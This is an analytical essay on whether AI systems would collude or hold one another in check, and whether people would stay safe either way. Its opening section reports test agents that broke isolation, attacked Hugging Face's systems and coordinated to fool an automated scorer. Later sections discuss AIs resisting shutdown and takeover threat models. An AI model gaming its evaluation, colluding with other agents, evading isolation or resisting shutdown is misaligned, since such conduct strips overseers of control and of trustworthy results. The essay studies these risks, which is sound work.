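The clearest example of large-scale cooperation between AI agents happened by accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

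OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

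The agents were surprisingly well organised. They divided up the work, and some passed their notes to others when their time was running out. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, contrary to what *Corrupted by Reasoning* would suggest.

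This cooperation may have been easier than it looks. Each agent had its own task, so one agent's success did not harm the others, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Many of the agents that took risks believed they had already ruined their own chances. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 appeared to want information about the scorer, and only 21 appeared to be motivated by helping the others. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this explained the agents' behaviour.

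The agents didn't behave like a single mind either, which suggests that even copies have some trouble coordinating. They overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about forty seconds to object. Another promised to make a sacrifice for the group, then tried to delay it for two hours while a third agent pressed it to keep its word. By 13 July at least 19 agents had set up a way of signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

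The attack is evidence against the idea that AI conspirators will distrust one another as coup plotters do. The agents often acknowledged that they were breaking the rules, and they worked with other rule-breakers anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out, and another limited what it was willing to do, but neither stopped the others.

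However, almost all of this evidence concerns copies of the same model. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. Agents from the two models worked together, which is modest evidence that different models from one developer would cooperate. The investigators could not rule out that other models played a small part, but they identified none from a rival developer, and no state had set the agents against one another. Other companies' agents have also set up message boards without permission, but that doesn't show that agents from two competing companies would help each other, especially if one could succeed only when the other failed.

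The investigation itself faced the problem of using one AI system to check another. The records were so long that the investigators had to give most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A competitor's model might have been a more independent judge, but using one would have meant sharing OpenAI's confidential records with it.

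## If AI systems hold one another in check, are people protected?

If AI systems with rival owners never collude, and none becomes strong enough to defeat the rest, no single system could take over the world. People might still lose most of what they have, because two powers that restrain each other can both take from someone weaker. For example, two supermarkets may compete for every customer and still pay the same farmer as little as they can.

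### Hume on creatures who can't resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume (1751) imagined a species that lived among people and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never make anyone regret mistreating it. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could not own anything, since they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and human kindness would be their only protection.

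Hume based this on his theory of why property exists. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would divide it up, and after a shipwreck the survivors grab whatever they can without asking whose it is. Between these extremes, property rules are useful because they let people keep what they make and trade it in peace. But a party that can take whatever it likes without consequences gains nothing from a rule against taking.

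Many people would say that such creatures had rights whether or not they could enforce them, and Hume may be wrong about what we would owe them. His argument is more useful as a prediction of how the strong will behave. Even that prediction may be too optimistic, because in one of his own examples the strong were not kind either. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves to be this far above the "Indians", and had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

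Hume also gives a more hopeful example. Men acting together were strong enough to deny women all property, but he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning some of the men over. He was too optimistic, since married women in England could own very little for another century. Even so, the weak may do better than his imaginary creatures if they can divide the strong.

### How a balance of power divided Africa

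European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. None of them dominated Europe during those years. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for trade and for claiming African coasts, and no African government took part.

Rivalry among the Europeans seems to have sped up the conquest, because each government feared that another would take whatever it left. King Leopold II of Belgium gained the Congo partly because each of the larger powers preferred a minor king there to one of its rivals. In 1898 British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. They settled the dispute the next year by agreeing on a boundary between their empires. The balance of power had protected Britain and France from each other, but it did not protect the people living on either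 side of that boundary.

In the Berlin agreement, the governments even promised to look after the survival and well-being of the "native tribes", something like Hume's gentle treatment. Leopold's agents then forced people in the Congo to collect rubber, and historians' estimates of the deaths run into the millions. Belgium took the territory from him only in 1908, after a long campaign by missionaries and journalists.

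The rivals could also cooperate when it suited them. In 1890 they agreed in Brussels to restrict sales of modern guns across most of tropical Africa. The official purpose was to suppress the slave trade, but the agreement also made it harder for Africans to resist conquest.

A few weaker states did use the rivalry to survive. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia acquired rifles from France, Russia and Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. It gave up large territories to both, opened its trade and hired advisers from several countries. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the centre of Siam, because both preferred a buffer to a shared border.

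But being between rivals is not enough to protect a country. Prussia, Russia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing Poland between 1772 and 1795. Ethiopia and Siam had rulers who could bargain for the whole country, and Ethiopia could inflict heavy losses on an invader. Both could also understand what the Europeans wanted and learn to use what the Europeans sold. People between rival AI systems might have a government to bargain for them, but they would find it much harder to understand the systems or copy their methods.

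### The 10% argument

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent AI systems than with one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values and could speak up for people. People could also join coalitions, as small states do.

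This depends on the chances being at least partly independent. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with a hundred it is nearly 100%. But if every developer uses the same training method, and the method either works for all systems or fails for all of them, the chance stays at 10% even with a thousand systems. If five developers use unrelated methods, and each method works for all of its developer's systems or for none, the chance that at least one system shares human values is about 41%, however many copies each developer runs.

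Developers could make the chances more independent by building their systems in different ways. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this might make it harder to align all the systems with one successful method. Greater variety could therefore lower the 10% chance.

A few advocates may also not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people might need a "critical mass" of friendly systems, and the result depends heavily on its size. The table assumes the chances are fully independent.

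| Friendly systems needed | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 10% of them | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% of them | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% of them | 10% | 7% | Practically zero |

With a hundred systems, the friendly share will almost certainly be close to a tenth. If a tenth is clearly enough to protect people, they are much safer than with a single system, but if it takes a third, they would be better off gambling on a single system. One friendly system would have almost no chance against nine equally strong opponents that combined, so it could protect people only if the other nine were divided or did not care much what happened to people.

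Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for lasting conflict, because people could die as bystanders in a long war that no AI could win. Suppose many systems would otherwise keep people safe, but fighting among them brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 37% over a century and falls to 10%, the same as for the single gamble, after about 230 years. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance takes about 2,300 years to fall to 10%.

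They don't estimate how likely such a conflict is, and they describe their preference for many systems as tentative. But their model gives some reason to worry, because it assumes that AI systems can't trust one another to keep a bargain, which would make it hard for them to end a war.

### Would the law protect people?

Hanson thinks people should care less about whether AI systems share their values and more about whether the systems obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and safety from thieves, and she needn't care much what her neighbours believe. He expects people to live comfortably on their "retirement income" if the machines keep the peace with them under the same law they use among themselves.

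A possible answer to Hume is that an AI might respect the property of people who could never hurt it, because robbing them would weaken a rule that protects it from other AIs.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings and secure property rights could support many of our descendants even if others became much richer. He concedes that the rich could outbid them for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. The problem could be bigger than that example suggests. Suppose people own 5% of an economy a hundred times its present size. They are five times as rich as before and can buy five times as many manufactured goods. But if AIs spend the same share of their money on land as people do, people can afford only 5% of the land. That would matter a great deal if AIs wanted the rest for power stations and people needed it to grow food.

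A more basic objection is that the strong can keep one law for themselves and another for everyone else. European governments in Africa took their agreements with one another seriously, but often used their treaties with African rulers mainly to prove to other Europeans that a territory was already taken. Hanson's argument holds only if the two laws are hard to separate, as they might be if people and AIs used the same banks and courts and owned shares in the same companies.

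Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs may not need law at all. If they can settle their differences easily, for example by merging, they have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone laws that protect people. He concludes that trying to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be futile. He also thinks that even a comfortable retirement for humanity would be an enormous loss, because people would control so little of what the universe could become.

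Even without merging, a few powerful AIs that could negotiate quickly might agree on new property rules that covered only themselves, and Hanson gives no reason why they couldn't.

A commenter on Hanson's essay expected laws to be fair only where nobody could cheat, and argued that such laws would have to stop anyone from centralising power. On that view, law depends on rivalry among AI systems, so it cannot replace that rivalry.

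### Can trade make peace worth keeping?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems a selfish reason to leave people alone. At present, companies own their AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them. A capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to resist, and its resistance would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Each side therefore does best to strike first, although both would be better off at peace.

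Promising not to switch the systems off wouldn't solve this, because people could break the promise whenever it became inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce billions of small bargains like this, which together could be worth more than a victory. No court could enforce a treaty between humanity and AI, since after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue.

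To see how this works, suppose an AI could seize resources worth 100 to it after the cost of fighting, or gain 10 a year from trading with people. If it values each year's gain at 95% of the one before, trading for ever is worth

10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200

and it does better to keep the peace. But if trade brings only 4 a year, trading is worth 80 and attacking pays better. The proposal therefore works only while people have enough to offer and are costly enough to defeat.

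Salib and Goldstein think that could be a long time, because of *comparative advantage*. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines does better to pay a person $50 for an hour of building inspection than to do it itself, even if it is an excellent inspector. This assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it has no reason to hire the person.

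Trade with Britain did not protect King Jaja of Opobo, who controlled much of the palm oil trade in the Niger Delta. When he signed a treaty with Britain in 1884, he had the clause on free trade removed. British merchants wanted to buy directly from the producers, so in 1887 a British consul invited him to a meeting, promised that he would be free to leave, and deported him. Britain had profited from trading with Jaja but expected to profit more without him, and he had no court where he could enforce the treaty.

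Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of roughly human ability. They accept that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. People would then be in much the same position as the creatures Hume imagined, who were too weak to resist humans. Legal rights for AI systems could help before that point, while both sides have something to lose.

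### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI attacking them or breaking the law. Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes one way this could happen. It is easier to train an AI to improve something measurable than to give people what they really want. If a police force used AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, the system could do so by preventing crime, but also by making people feel safe or discouraging them from complaining.

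At first, when AI systems raise the numbers used to measure progress, people's lives usually improve too. As the systems get better at raising the numbers, they can do so without improving people's lives, and people may have to ask other AI systems whether anything is wrong. Competition among AIs does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a company that refused to use such systems might lose customers to one that did, even if neither wanted to use them.

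Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even over institutions that don't care about them. If AI can replace people in all of these roles, the institutions can carry on without them and have less reason to serve them. Losses of influence can also reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

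Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate democracy. If AI takes most people's jobs, most voters will want the government to tax AI and share out the money. People could then spend that money, and companies would still compete to sell them what they want. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters would greatly outnumber its owners and could tax it heavily or take it over.

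They also dispute a comparison with *rentier states*, governments that live on income from a source such as oil and can therefore ignore their citizens. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who says that the income has to come mainly from abroad and that only a few people can be involved in producing it. If millions of citizens owned AI systems, they could threaten to stop work and cut off the government's revenue, much as workers can strike today. Norway's government earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters.

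Norway is an encouraging example, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and civil servants. If a president ignored an election today, many police officers, soldiers and civil servants might refuse to obey. AI systems might not refuse, and AI police could also seize the machines of any owner who went on strike. The reply by Goldstein and Salib is therefore strongest if AI transforms the economy but the government still needs people to carry out its orders.

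Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar problem elsewhere in their paper. According to one well-known theory, the rich gave poor people the vote because they feared a revolution, and the poor would not have believed a promise to share wealth without it. If AI made revolution impossible, this reason for sharing power would disappear. They answer that new technology may instead give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AIs working for the government may make demands of their own. More powerful weapons would protect people's influence by making the world more dangerous. If AIs could make demands, they would have bargaining power, but they might not use it on people's behalf.

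Goldstein and Salib worry less about wages than Kulveit and colleagues do. They argue that people may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them, and that these jobs may pay more as AI makes everyone richer. But they accept that wages could fall if AIs need the same scarce resources that keep people alive.

Goldstein and Salib admit that AI voters would be a serious problem. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and if a developer could run 200 million copies of one model, the copies would outnumber those voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest changing the voting rules or preventing a majority from removing some human rights.

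Keeping the vote for humans would avoid this, but their proposal to let AIs own property creates another problem. The threat of a strike works because citizens own the machines. If AIs owned themselves and earned most of the income, the government would depend on taxes from AIs, and the AIs, rather than citizens, could go on strike.
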